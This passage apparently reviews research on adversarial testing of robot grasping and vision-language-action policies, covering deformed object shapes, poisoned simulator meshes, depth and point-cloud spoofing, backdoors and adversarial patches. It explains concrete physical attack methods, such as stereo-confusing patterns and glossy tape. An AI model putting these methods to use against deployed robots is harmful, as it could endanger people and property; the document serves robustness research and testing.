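For grasping, Goel and colleagues used Contact-GraspNet, the detector that treats every measured point as a possible finger contact. The robot executed the highest-ranked grasp that passed some geometric checks, lifted the object and shook it 10 cm sideways. The attempt failed if the object slipped at any point. The test used 22 objects from the YCB set, and the robot could grasp each one in at least 25% of attempts before it was deformed.

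That is low, given that a real arm using the detector picked up 84% of unfamiliar objects at the first attempt. Part of the reason may be that Sundermeyer and colleagues designed the detector for point clouds that show only part of a scene, whereas the simulation combined the views from six depth cameras into a complete one. The complete point cloud did at least include the far side of the object.

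The table gives the largest drop in success rate that each version of the search found, averaged over the objects. The drops are relative, so a 76.3% drop would lower an 80% success rate to 19%.

| Choice of handles | Deformation | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Optimised | 76.3% |
| All candidate points | Optimised | 71.4% |
| Random | Optimised | 68.4% |
| Vision-language model | Random | 65.1% |
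| By hand | Optimised | 63.4% |
| Random | Random | 63.3% |
| Vision-language model | Optimised, small displacements only | 58.3% |

With the same handles, Gaussian noise alone cut the success rate by 65.1%, about 85% of the full method's drop. The optimiser's contribution looks somewhat larger when measured by the remaining successes, which it cut from 35% of the original rate to 24%. But most of the drop doesn't depend on the optimiser. Hand-picked handles with the optimiser did no better than random handles with random noise.

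Shapes that defeat Contact-GraspNet seem to be common among those similar to ordinary objects, so finding one takes little searching. Either the network performs badly on unfamiliar shapes in general, or many of these deformations make the object harder for any gripper to hold. In attacks on pixels, by contrast, random noise barely affected the diffusion policy that Chen and colleagues attacked, while their optimised perturbations almost always made it fail.

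The optimiser was faster, reaching a 50% drop after 7.3 rounds on average, while both random versions took exactly 10.00. Taken literally, the 10.00 means that no object reached a 50% drop before the last round. That is odd, because independent random shapes should sometimes reach it early by chance. The figure would make more sense if the shapes had drifted steadily further from the original.

The 58.3% for small displacements has no matching result for random displacements under the same cap, so it is unknown how much of it is due to the optimiser. Goel and colleagues also report that these shapes are hardly more complex than the originals, as measured by the entropy of surface angles, which EGAD also uses. This measure is a poor guide to graspability, because a bottle widened evenly until it no longer fits in the gripper has almost the same entropy as before.

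### The worst of 100 shapes

Every figure in the table is the largest drop among all the shapes a search tried. This is reasonable for red-teaming, which aims to find the worst case, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would fail on a dented or slightly different bottle. The average success rate over the random shapes would be more useful for that.

Choosing the worst measurement also exaggerates the drop. Suppose the true success rate stayed at 50% under all 100 deformations. A rate measured from 64 attempts has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the lowest of 100 such rates would be around 34%, a false relative drop of 31%. The false drop would be about 16% for an object with a true rate of 80%, and about half for one at 25%, the lowest rate allowed in the test.

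Luck cannot explain an average drop of 76%, but it probably adds to it, especially for objects the robot already handled badly. It matters less for comparisons within the table, as long as each version tried the same number of shapes. Goel and colleagues also fixed the simulator's random seed, which may have given every shape the same 64 starting positions. That would reduce the noise, but the search could then fit a shape to those positions. Rerunning the chosen shape from new positions would correct for both luck and overfitting.

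### Drawers and plugs

The other two tasks used more rollouts per shape (128 for inserting a USB plug and 4,096 for opening a drawer), so chance affects their results much less.

| Task | Handles chosen by model | Handles chosen by hand | By hand, small displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, no camera | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, with point cloud | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |

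The drawer figures measure the drop in how far the drawer opened, so with the worst shape it barely moved. For the drawer, the handles that the vision-language model chose produced much larger changes in complexity than the hand-picked ones but reduced the robot's performance less. The model also struggled with the USB plug, perhaps because its training data included few manufacturing parts.

Two of these policies receive no information about shape. The drawer policy's input consists of joint positions and velocities, the direction to the handle, and the drawer's position and speed. The first plug policy gets the arm's joint positions, the pose of the hand and a slightly noisy target. Both policies fail because they make movements suited to the old object, not because they misperceive the new one. Here "adversarial" means only that somebody searched for a shape that those movements don't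 suit.

### Printed shapes on two robots

Goel and colleagues then printed four of the shapes in PLA, a common plastic, and tested them on real robot arms. The intervals below are rough 95% ranges calculated from the trial counts.

| Object | Trials per shape | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 40 | 90% (77–96%) | 22.5% (12–38%) |
| USB plug, second shape | 40 | 90% (77–96%) | 55% (40–69%) |
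| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% (58–92%) | 30% (15–52%) |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% (70–97%) | 35% (18–57%) |

The two intervals don't overlap in any row, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the failures. The size of the drop is much less certain, particularly for the bottle, where the true loss could be anywhere from 20 to 70 points. According to Goel and colleagues' project page, the undeformed bottle and screwdriver were also 3D prints, so a change from ordinary plastic or metal to PLA can't have caused the failures.

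Choosing the worst of many shapes can't have exaggerated the plug result by much. In simulation, the policy inserted the original plug in 96% of attempts and the first adversarial plug in 25%, a relative drop of 74%. That matches the largest drop found with hand-picked handles, so the printed plug appears to be the shape that produced it. On the real arm, the policy did slightly worse with this plug than in simulation and slightly better with the second (55% on the arm, 45% in simulation).

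Some of this agreement comes from the way the plugs were made. Isaac Gym approximates each deformed plug with convex pieces, and Goel and colleagues printed this approximation instead of the smooth mesh. They did so partly because some of the meshes had holes or walls too thin to print. The real plugs therefore had the same geometry as the simulated ones. This is a sensible way to test the policy, but it makes the simulator look more accurate than it would with an ordinary manufactured part.

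The hardware tests did not include a randomly deformed print of each object. Random deformation caused most of the drop in performance in simulation, so a randomly deformed bottle might have lowered it nearly as much as the optimised one on hardware too. Results for the other 20 household objects would also help, since the two that were printed may not be typical.

### Whether a good grasp was still there

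For grasping, $J$ estimates the quality of the grasp that the network chooses. In the earlier notation this is $M(O') - R(O')$, where $M$ is the quality of the best available grasp (not the mesh) and $R$ is the network's regret. The search can lower this difference by making every grasp on the object poor or by leading the network to a bad one, and the objective does not reward the second more than the first.

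The plugs give the clearest evidence that the first policy's movements were fragile. After retraining in simulation, the policy inserted the same two printed shapes in 90% and 82.5% of trials on the same arm, so both shapes could be inserted with better movements. The retrained policy still received no information about the plug's shape, and it still worked with the original plug.

Goel and colleagues report no comparable test for the bottle and the screwdriver. The robot picked up the altered bottle 6 times in 20 and the screwdriver 7 times, so neither was impossible to grasp. But those successes could come from a few good grasps that the network only sometimes found, or from mediocre grasps that hold about a third of the time. The robot failed to lift the screwdriver because it placed its grasp badly, which suggests that the network made a mistake. The bottle slipped out of the fingers,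 which could happen even with the best grasp available.

The hardware tests executed only the network's most confident grasp in each trial. Contact-GraspNet makes predictions at up to 2,048 points, so the easiest next step would be to try some of its lower-ranked grasps. If the fifth-ranked grasp holds the bottle reliably, the problem was the ranking. Researchers could also test another detector on the same prints. *GraspGen* (2025) reports beating Contact-GraspNet by 16.9%, and if its grasps held the altered bottle with the same gripper, that would show the bottle is graspable.

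A more complete test would label the altered shape the way the training data was labelled. The dataset behind Contact-GraspNet has about 2,000 simulated grasps per mesh. Running 2,000 sampled grasps on one CrashShape would add about a third to the 6,400 rollouts the search used, and would give a decent estimate of $M(O')$. The best few grasps would then need a fresh set of rollouts, because picking the best of 2,000 noisy results biases the estimate in the opposite direction, making the shape look easier to grasp than it is.

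### Later searches

Spending hours of simulation on each object is practical for a test but too slow for producing thousands of shapes. Goel's master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), introduces CrashGen, a diffusion model trained on the deformations that earlier searches found. CrashGen takes an object's point cloud and generates a harmful deformation in seconds. In simulation, it produced failure-inducing variants for more than 80% of objects it had not trained on. This suggests that the weak spots follow a pattern shared across objects, but random deformations also cause many failures, so the 80% means little without a random baseline for comparison. The thesis also reports that retraining Contact-GraspNet on such variants improved its grasping of held-out objects, which is indirect evidence that better grasps were available than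 the ones the original network produced.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, use a similar search for a different attack. A simulator stores two shapes for each object, a detailed one for drawing it and a coarser one for computing contact. The attacker publishes a 3D model online in which only the contact shape is wrong, so a robot trained with it learns to handle the wrong shape. To find this shape, Xu and colleagues smoothly deform the contact mesh and test each candidate in simulation, using a scripted grasp in place of the victim's policy, which the attacker doesn't know. Policies trained on poisoned models of YCB objects picked them up in 89% of simulated attempts with those models and 33% with the correct contact shapes. On a real robot, the success rate fell by an average of 62 percentage points over three objects.

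The real object in this attack is ordinary, so the first part of the decomposition, the increase in the object's difficulty, is zero. The policy fails because of what it learned. This makes the result easier to interpret than a CrashShape, but the attack requires the victim to download the model and train on it, and the result doesn't show how a properly trained policy would handle an unusual object.

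Searches against vision-language-action models have mostly varied things other than object shape. The earlier tests that *FATE-VLA* (2026) reviews change lighting, viewpoints, object arrangements and instructions, and its own search covers object configurations and layouts. *Tex3D* (2026) and Lee and colleagues optimise the colours on an object without changing its shape. The benchmark *Colosseum V2* (2026) changes the size of the handled object, but as a fixed test condition rather than through a search. Shape would be a natural next target, since *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) lists object geometry among the variations to which these models remain highly sensitive.

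The closest precedent for such a search is Q-DEG, from *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It varies 25 numbers describing object positions, the camera, the light and surface colours, and runs the vision-language-action model four times in each scene. Like EGAD's algorithm, it stores its results in a grid to keep them varied, but it derives the grid's axes from the model's internal activations at the start of a rollout. If all four rollouts fail, Q-DEG sets the scene's failure score to zero, because the task may have become impossible.

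Geometric Red-Teaming has no such rule, but adding one would be easy. One success shows that the task can be done, though not that it can be done reliably. With only four rollouts, the rule also discards many usable scenes, since the model has a 41% chance of failing all four in a scene where it succeeds 20% of the time. With 64 rollouts per shape that would almost never happen, but 100 shapes would then need 6,400 rollouts for a single object. Four rollouts per shape would reduce the total to 400, but each shape's score would have a standard error of up to 25 percentage points.

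## Attacks through depth images and point clouds

An attacker can corrupt the depth data that the network receives instead of changing the object's shape. The object is then no harder to hold, so any extra failures come from the data or the grasp the network outputs.

In *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (2024), Alharthi and Brandão attacked grasp-quality networks digitally by changing one pixel of the depth image, and physically by placing a barely visible sphere in the scene. Wang and colleagues describe this work as extending attack techniques from image classifiers to grasp-quality networks. King's College London's *Cybersecurity* page also lists a paper Brandão co-wrote on physical attacks against motion planners, the software that chooses the arm's path.

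### One pixel or one small sphere

A one-pixel attack on a depth image has only three unknowns: the pixel's row, column and new depth. An attack with a sphere has four, three for the sphere's position and one for its radius. With so few unknowns, the attacker doesn't need gradients and can use an evolutionary search, the usual method for one-pixel attacks on image classifiers. The search tries many candidates, keeps the most damaging and varies them.

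Like other pixel attacks, the digital attack needs access to the camera's data, so it is more useful for testing how fragile the network is than as a practical attack. Real depth cameras often return isolated wrong values, so if one bad pixel can mislead a network, the network may also fail by accident. Changing random pixels by the same amount would show how often this happens.

A 3 × 3 median filter should stop most one-pixel attacks. It replaces each depth with the median of the nine depths in the block centred on it, which removes a single extreme value. A 5 mm sphere is harder to remove. If the camera is 70 cm away, with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.3 mm, so the sphere covers about 12 pixels and the filter doesn't remove its centre. But a sphere lying on the table changes the depth by at most 5 mm, about the size of the noise that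 Mahler and colleagues added in training. A sphere held in the air on a thin wire could change the depth much more.

Lowering a network's scores doesn't necessarily change what the robot does. If the attack lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the robot executes the same grasp, unless it refuses to grasp when all the scores are low. To make the robot drop the object, the attacker has to get a bad grasp ranked above every good one. Evaluations should therefore measure the network's regret, which is the difference in actual quality between the best available grasp and the one it chose, rather than the change in its scores.

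### Moving, adding and removing points

An attacker who can edit a 6-DoF detector's point cloud has three options:

- **Move points.** Projected gradient descent works as it does for pixels, with the points' coordinates as the variables and a limit on how far each may move.
- **Add points.** The attacker starts with copies of existing points and moves only the copies.
- **Remove points.** Deletion is all-or-nothing, so the attacker estimates how much each point matters to the output, deletes the most important ones and repeats.

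Some networks are especially sensitive to a few points. PointNet, the design behind PointNetGPD, computes a set of features for every point and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. With 1,024 features, at most 1,024 points determine the result, and deleting any other point does not change it. A single added point can replace several of these largest values.

A physical attacker has much less freedom. A depth camera measures one distance per pixel, which software converts to a point

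$$\mathbf{p}_{uv} = z_{uv}\,\mathbf{r}_{uv},$$

where $z_{uv}$ is the measured depth at pixel $(u,v)$ and $\mathbf{r}_{uv}$ is the fixed direction in which that pixel looks. Nothing in front of the camera can change $\mathbf{r}_{uv}$, so a point can only move towards the camera or away from it. Many digital attacks also move points sideways, which no physical object could reproduce from a single view.

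Moving a point normally means changing the surface, with a bump to bring it closer or a hollow to push it back. That is a shape attack again. The exception is a surface that makes the camera measure the wrong distance. A stereo depth camera finds distance by matching the same detail in two images taken a small distance $B$ apart. If a printed pattern repeats every $p$ millimetres, the camera may match one repeat with the next, and the point appears at

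$$z' = \frac{zB}{B \pm p}.$$

A repeating printed pattern could make a stereo camera match the wrong repeats and misjudge depth, without any change to the object's shape. If the lenses are 5 cm apart and the surface is 50 cm away, a pattern that repeats every 5 mm could make a point appear about 4.5 cm closer or 5.6 cm further away. Many stereo cameras project infrared dots onto the scene to prevent such mismatches, and ink that looks dark to a person may be nearly invisible in infrared. An attacker would therefore have to test the pattern on the robot's own camera.

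Adding a point requires an object, and the object hides whatever is behind it, so with one camera every added point replaces another. Small objects may also disappear when software thins out the cloud. If it randomly keeps 20,000 of the 307,200 points in a 640 × 480 image, a 5 mm sphere would contribute less than one point on average and would have a 44% chance of contributing none. A 2 cm sphere would contribute about 13 points but would be much easier for a person to notice.

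To remove points from a point cloud, an attacker must either block the sensor's view or use a surface the sensor can't read. A blocking object adds points of its own, but transparent, mirror-like or very dark surfaces can leave a gap, so a strip of glossy tape could hide the edge of a box. The planner may then treat the gap as free space and move a finger into it. Tape can also make the box more slippery and therefore harder to hold. To separate these effects, the robot could execute a grasp on the taped box that was planned before the tape was applied.

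### Detectors that can try another grasp

A 6-DoF detector can return hundreds of grasps for one scene. If an attack ruins the first, the robot may still have good ones further down the list.

How much this helps depends on the attack. An attacker who tries to suppress the good grasps has to suppress all of them, and a small sphere beside a mug's handle may hardly affect the predictions on its far side. It is enough, however, to raise the score of a single bad grasp. The robot executes it, fails, takes another image and may choose the same grasp again, because the object that caused the error is still there. The robot can benefit from its other grasps only if it notices the failure and remembers which grasp it tried, and if the first attempt hasn't knocked the object off the table.

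Second attempts are less effective than first ones even without an attack. Contact-GraspNet picked up 84% of objects at the first attempt and 90% within two, so the second attempt succeeded after only about 4 in 10 of the failures. If second attempts had succeeded as often as first ones, the total would have been 97%, but whatever caused the first failure often caused the second too.

An attack can also affect many grasps at once. Contact-GraspNet calculates the gripper's position from a measured contact point, so if a patterned surface appears 4.5 cm too close, every grasp on that surface shifts by about the same distance. The fingers would then close in the air above a flat object.

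A direct test on Contact-GraspNet, AnyGrasp or the GraspNet-1Billion baselines would keep the object fixed, allow only changes that the camera could measure, and execute the top-ranked grasp and several lower-ranked ones. Goel and colleagues' attack on Contact-GraspNet changed the object's shape, so it was not such a test. Results for point-cloud classifiers can't replace one, because a classifier produces one label for the whole cloud and has no second grasp to try. In 2025, Wang and colleagues described research on attacks against grasping as relatively limited.

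### Raising a hand's score to protect it

Attacks on grasp scores can also make a robot safer. A network that can grasp unfamiliar objects may also try to grasp a person's hand, or choose an object so close to the hand that the opening gripper hits it. In *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction*, Li, Beuran and Chong (2025) use an adversarial patch to steer the gripper away from the hand and objects close to it.

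Their method relies on an effect reported in *Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping* (Li, Gao and Chong, 2025). That attack changes the order in which the robot grasps objects by using a backdoor, a response planted in the network that a chosen trigger sets off. In the experiments, an object with a high grasp score lowered the scores of objects within about 0.5 to 1 cm of it. One possible reason is that the training labels give a score of 1 to the central third of each good grasp and 0 to everything else, so the network may learn that the area just beside a very good grasp is usually a bad place to grasp.

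The policy therefore gives the hand a very high score, which lowers the scores of its neighbours, and then rules out the hand itself. It starts from a patch computed in advance. With $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the predicted scores inside and outside the patch, the loss is

$$L = -\mathrm{mean}(Q_{\text{in}}) + 0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_{\text{in}}) + 0.5\,\big|\min Q_{\text{in}} - \max Q_{\text{out}}\big| + 0.1\,L_{tv},$$

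averaged over a batch of training images. The first two terms make the scores inside the patch high and even, and $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The third is meant to lift the patch's worst pixel to the level of the best pixel elsewhere. Because of the absolute value, it also pulls that pixel back down once it has passed this level. A term that stopped at zero would avoid this.

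During optimisation, the patch appears at random positions and at 10% to 100% of full size. Li and colleagues leave out the other variations that a printed patch would need, because nobody prints this one. For every camera frame, the software then:

1. Finds the hand with a segmentation network.
2. Replaces the hand's pixels with the matching part of the patch.
3. Adjusts those pixels by gradient descent to raise the hand's average score, changing each by at most 8/255.
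4. Runs the grasp network on the altered image.
5. Sets all scores on the hand to zero and executes the best remaining grasp.

The hand, the objects and the robot are physical, but the patch exists only in the image. This is much easier than a physical attack because the robot's operator has the network's weights, controls the camera stream, and can recompute the pattern for each frame. This version changes only colour, and Li and colleagues modified GG-CNN, which normally uses depth, to take colour images.

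The first test measured the share of patch pixels with a predicted score above 0.5. On OCID, a dataset of cluttered scenes, the share was at least 90% for all six networks. On Cornell, which shows single objects, it ranged from 27% to 99%. Step 3 raised the share by less than two percentage points on average. A high share shows that the patch scores well, but not that it lowers the scores of nearby objects, so the robot tests matter more.

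### Tests with a hand beside the best object

In the main tests, a person held a hand within 0.5 cm of the highest-scoring object without touching it. The first test used pairs of objects and counted how often the network's best grasp was on neither the hand nor the object beside it. The second test used clutter and counted collisions with the hand. The robot stopped at a safe height and then descended slowly.

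| Treatment of the hand | Best grasp away from the hand | Collisions in clutter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 62% |
| Scores on the hand set to zero | 15% | 58% |
| Zeroed area widened by 10 pixels | 40% | 51% |
| Area widened by 15 pixels, with scores reduced gradually | 58% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 88–89% | 13–16% |

The first two collision rates come from scenes with 10 objects, and the next two from harder scenes with 30 objects and more than one hand. With the patch, there were 16 collisions in 100 attempts in the easier scenes and 20 in 150 in the harder ones. The difference within each pair of rates is far too large to be chance. The patch also had little effect on grasping in general, since 80% of grasps succeeded with hands present and 81% without.

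The task may not need an adversarial patch. Widening the zeroed area by 10 pixels probably covers only the near edge of most objects, leaving the grasp at the centre available. Li and colleagues kept the area small because a larger one would rule out too much of the workspace. But these networks also predict how far the gripper will open, so the software could check for collisions directly by drawing the open gripper at each proposed grasp and rejecting any grasp where it overlaps the hand. The comparison includes neither this check nor a control with a random pattern on the hand.

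The protection also weakens as the hand gets farther from the object, even though a gripper finger can easily hit a hand 1 or 2 cm away. In another test, with 39 objects and five trials each, the policy chose a grasp away from the hand in 93% of trials when the hand touched the object, 81% at 0.5 cm, 48% at 1 cm and 17% at 2 cm. The last figure is close to the 13% without protection in the earlier test.

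The adjustment in step 3 reduced collisions from 20 to 12 in 100 attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The adjustment may help more when the hand is moving. In a separate test, a person moved a hand towards the target, away and back again, and the robot had to turn away, return and turn away again. The robot did so in 84% of 150 trials with the adjustment and 75% without. The whole process takes 76 milliseconds per frame, which allows about 13 frames a second.

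Five robotics researchers who tried the system rated its safety at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the unmodified network. Even so, a robot that hits a hand in 13% of attempts needs other protection. If the segmentation network misses the hand, the software neither applies the patch nor sets the hand's scores to zero.

### Adding a depth patch

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, extend the method to networks that use colour and depth together. They optimise a colour patch and a depth patch with the same loss, then write each into the hand's area of the corresponding image. The depth patch isn't physical either, and reproducing it would take a glove whose surface rose and fell from one pixel to the next.

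The first of the new version's three changes is to the starting patches. The colour patch still starts from uniform random values, while the depth patch starts from a normal distribution centred on zero, to match how the network's depth input is scaled. But the software then clips the depth values to between 0 and 1, which sets about half of them to zero.

The second change balances the two gradients. Grasp networks tend to be more sensitive to depth, so Xie and colleagues multiply the colour gradient by

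$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{depth}} L\|}{\|\nabla_{\text{colour}} L\|/3},$$

where $L$ is now the negative of the hand's average score and the 3 is the number of colour channels. In the original policy, the update uses only the sign of each gradient. If the new one does the same, multiplying by a positive number has no effect.

The third change allows larger adjustments to distant depth values, because depth cameras are noisier further away:

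$$\epsilon'(d) = \epsilon\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the colour limit of 8/255, $d$ is the measured depth, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the limit grows.

Xie and colleagues tested each change on three networks. Each change raised the share of high-scoring pixels for two networks and lowered it for the third, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. They attribute the decreases to networks originally designed for only one kind of input. The results for GR-ConvNet and FCG-Net in the test of the third change appear under each other's names in the main results table, so it is unclear which of the two got worse.

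In the robot trials, the hand again moved towards the target, away and back. The robot responded correctly in 21 of 25 trials with the general patches and in 23 of 25 when it also adapted them to the hand. A difference of two trials is too small to show that adapting them helped. The tests didn't include an unprotected robot or a colour-only patch for comparison, and the earlier policy had already reached 84% in a similar test with more objects. The depth patch may help networks that need depth, but these trials can't show how much.

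Both policies work with networks that score every pixel for grasps from above. A 6-DoF detector that works on a point cloud may not lower the scores of a hand's neighbours in the same way, so the method would need new tests on such detectors.

An attacker could also use this effect by placing a printed pattern that the network scores highly beside an object, which might make the robot ignore the object. The pattern would have to work after printing and under different lighting, and if it behaved like the patch on the hand, it would have to lie within about a centimetre of the object.

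## Failures caused by ordinary clutter, colours and lighting

Robots running learned policies often fail when somebody moves the camera, changes the lighting or leaves an extra object on the table. These ordinary failures are the baseline for judging any attack.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), an early benchmark, varied lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and the look and size of objects, and its simulated and real results agreed closely. Most later tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks on which good vision-language-action models now succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, so a policy can score well by repeating memorised movements.

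### Which changes hurt most

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one thing at a time. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten, then for one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, with and without a wrist camera. The last column is for MCF-Proto (*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, 2026), a newer model that expresses movements relative to the scene in view instead of a fixed reference frame.

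| Change | Ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | Without wrist camera | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 97% | 95% | – |
| Background and table texture | 68% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 82% | 73% | 80% |
| Lighting | 61% | 86% | 68% | 98% |
| Object layout | 61% | 77% | 72% | 82% |
| Blur, fog and other image noise | 51% | 77% | 51% | 84% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31% | 37% | 44% | 66% |
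| Camera position | 28% | 60% | 17% | 70% |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduce success the most. A wrist camera helps a great deal when the camera is moved, because the test moves only the fixed camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera's image, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. Such policies therefore still have a useful second view when only the fixed camera can see an adversarial patch.

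The ranking depends on how large each change was, and no common scale exists for comparing a new camera angle with a new tablecloth. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some doubled the camera's distance or moved the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene. The average also covers fewer than ten independent designs, since five of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA, an open-source model.

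"Object layout" covers both adding unfamiliar objects, which barely affected five of the models, and moving the target, which greatly reduced their performance. Zhou and colleagues found the same sensitivity to position. OpenVLA and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, failed completely once the target had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. π0's successor, π0.5, kept working until the shift reached about 0.4 units.

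*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 93,800 runs under 22 kinds of disturbance, including delayed commands and faulty joint readings. Adding an object did the least harm, and the models kept 78% of their normal success rate on average. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, leaving 33%. Weaknesses also differed between models, with motion blur leaving one model with 2% of its normal success rate and another with 69%.

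Newer models do better on these tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one of them, ABot-M0, succeeded in 97% of LIBERO runs and 80% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without being trained on the variants. The 80% slightly understates its performance, because Fei and colleagues had removed variants that most models could solve.

### When extra objects matter

Distractors do much more damage in other tests than on LIBERO, where they look nearly harmless. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added 1 to 12 household objects to standard tasks in SIMPLER, a simulator whose backgrounds come from real images. They left space around the target, kept at least half of it visible, and excluded objects that would make the instruction ambiguous. Over 6,000 scenes, the success rates of three models fell: π0's from 71% to 47%, CogACT's from 74% to 48%, and SpatialVLA's from 59% to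 24%. Beyond about five objects, adding more made little difference.

Part of the difficulty is physical, because objects get in the arm's way. The robot touched a distractor in 84% of π0's runs and 87% of CogACT's. The published rates imply that CogACT succeeded in about 80% of runs without contact and 43% of runs with it, so collisions could account for its entire drop in success. SpatialVLA succeeded in 27% of runs without contact and 23% with it, so most of its failures must have another cause. These rates don't establish what caused the failures, because an arm that reaches for the wrong object will also touch it.

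*RoboPRO* (2026) places obstacles in the space the arm sweeps through in a successful demonstration. A failure there could come from poor vision or poor obstacle avoidance. To test only whether an object misleads the policy, the experimenter has to put it where the arm doesn't need to go.

Objects that resemble the target cause a different kind of failure. In Rasouli and colleagues' scenes, robots picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and a blue can of Spam instead of a green can of 7UP. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, asked π0 to put a "spoon with green handle" on a towel. It succeeded in 85% of runs with no distractors and in 57% with four objects of the same kind that differed in details such as colour. When they asked for a "green spoon" instead, the success rate fell only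 from 86% to 75%.

Clutter doesn't always make robots less successful. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, a moderate number of extra objects slightly improved success. Song and colleagues suggest this is because such scenes look more like the crowded ones in the training data.

### Why policies depend on irrelevant things

A cloned policy is trained only to reproduce the demonstrated actions, so if every demonstration uses the same table and lights, training does not penalize the policy for relying on them.

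In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained two diffusion policies on more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations with varied objects and distractors, but always on a pink background under the same lighting. In more than 500 trials on a real arm, one policy performed fairly well with a laptop, a bin or a person near the table, but did worse under coloured lights or on a different background. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to 10%.

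They also predicted much of this without running the robot. They edited photographs to show each change, then measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image was from those of the training images. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. This supports the idea that the policies fail because the scene is unfamiliar.

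Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on about 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lights, textures and added objects. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%. The new data didn't vary the arm's starting pose, and the success rate with a changed starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%.

Pooling data from many laboratories may not solve the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that a policy can learn false associations between a scene's appearance and the right action if each dataset has little variety and looks different from the others.

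Policies can also memorise where to reach. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty spot. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, trained no policy and instead replayed actions from the demonstrations most similar to the current scene. This method had a 92% success rate on LIBERO, and its success rate fell less on LIBERO-Plus than that of any policy they compared it with.

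Memorised positions may explain why distractors have so little effect on LIBERO. A policy that always reaches for the same spot won't reach for a similar object elsewhere, but it will miss the target if somebody moves it. When Fei and colleagues changed the instructions, a robot told to pick up the butter still picked up the alphabet soup from the original task. This casts doubt on their interpretation of the small effect of added objects as a sign that the models focus on the target.

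A policy that searches for its target by appearance must match words to objects, and training on actions can weaken that ability. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes models that picked up a single object shown to them almost regardless of which object the instruction named. π0.5 did better in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where it correctly refused a red block standing in for a red apple in 85% of trials. But on a cluttered desk with an unfamiliar layout, every model tested often grasped the wrong objects.

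### Removing distractors from the image

If a distractor misleads a policy through the camera, erasing it from the image should restore performance. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, tested this on a real arm. Their system works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects that are irrelevant to the task.
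2. A segmentation model finds their pixels.
3. The system blurs each object in turn and measures how much the policy's planned movement changes.
4. If the change exceeds 2 mm, an image editor paints the object out.

Adding five distractors cut the success rate of Octo, a small diffusion-based model, from 67% to about 27% (30 trials). Erasing only the distractors that affected Octo's movements from its camera images restored the rate to 67%. Erasing every distractor did not fully restore it, possibly because Octo's training scenes contained clutter and the editing left visible flaws.

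OpenVLA succeeded in all 15 trials of another task without distractors and in 60% with them. Erasing objects raised its success rate to 80% or 85%, a gain of only three or four trials, which could easily be chance. The vision-language model had also missed some of the distractors.

Song and colleagues used a simpler rule in simulation, erasing any object on a list of likely distractors while protecting the target, its destination and the arm. With 18 objects resembling the target spoon, this raised π0's success rate from 43% to 77.5% over 200 runs. The rate was only 56.5% when the gaps were filled with a flat colour instead of a realistic background. On the carrot task, where moderate clutter had helped, erasing the clutter made the policy perform worse.

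Performance recovered even though the objects were still on the table, so much of the damage came through the image. Erasing objects from the image is dangerous, though, because the policy can't steer around them. Hancock and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing distractors that didn't change the path the arm needed to take. Both systems assume that nobody moves the objects during the task.

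### Ordinary objects in the worst places

A random scene may be much easier than the worst arrangement of the same objects. *RoboMD* (2024) trains a separate policy by reinforcement learning to find combinations of colours, shapes and darkness that make a robot fail. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares random changes with changes found by search.

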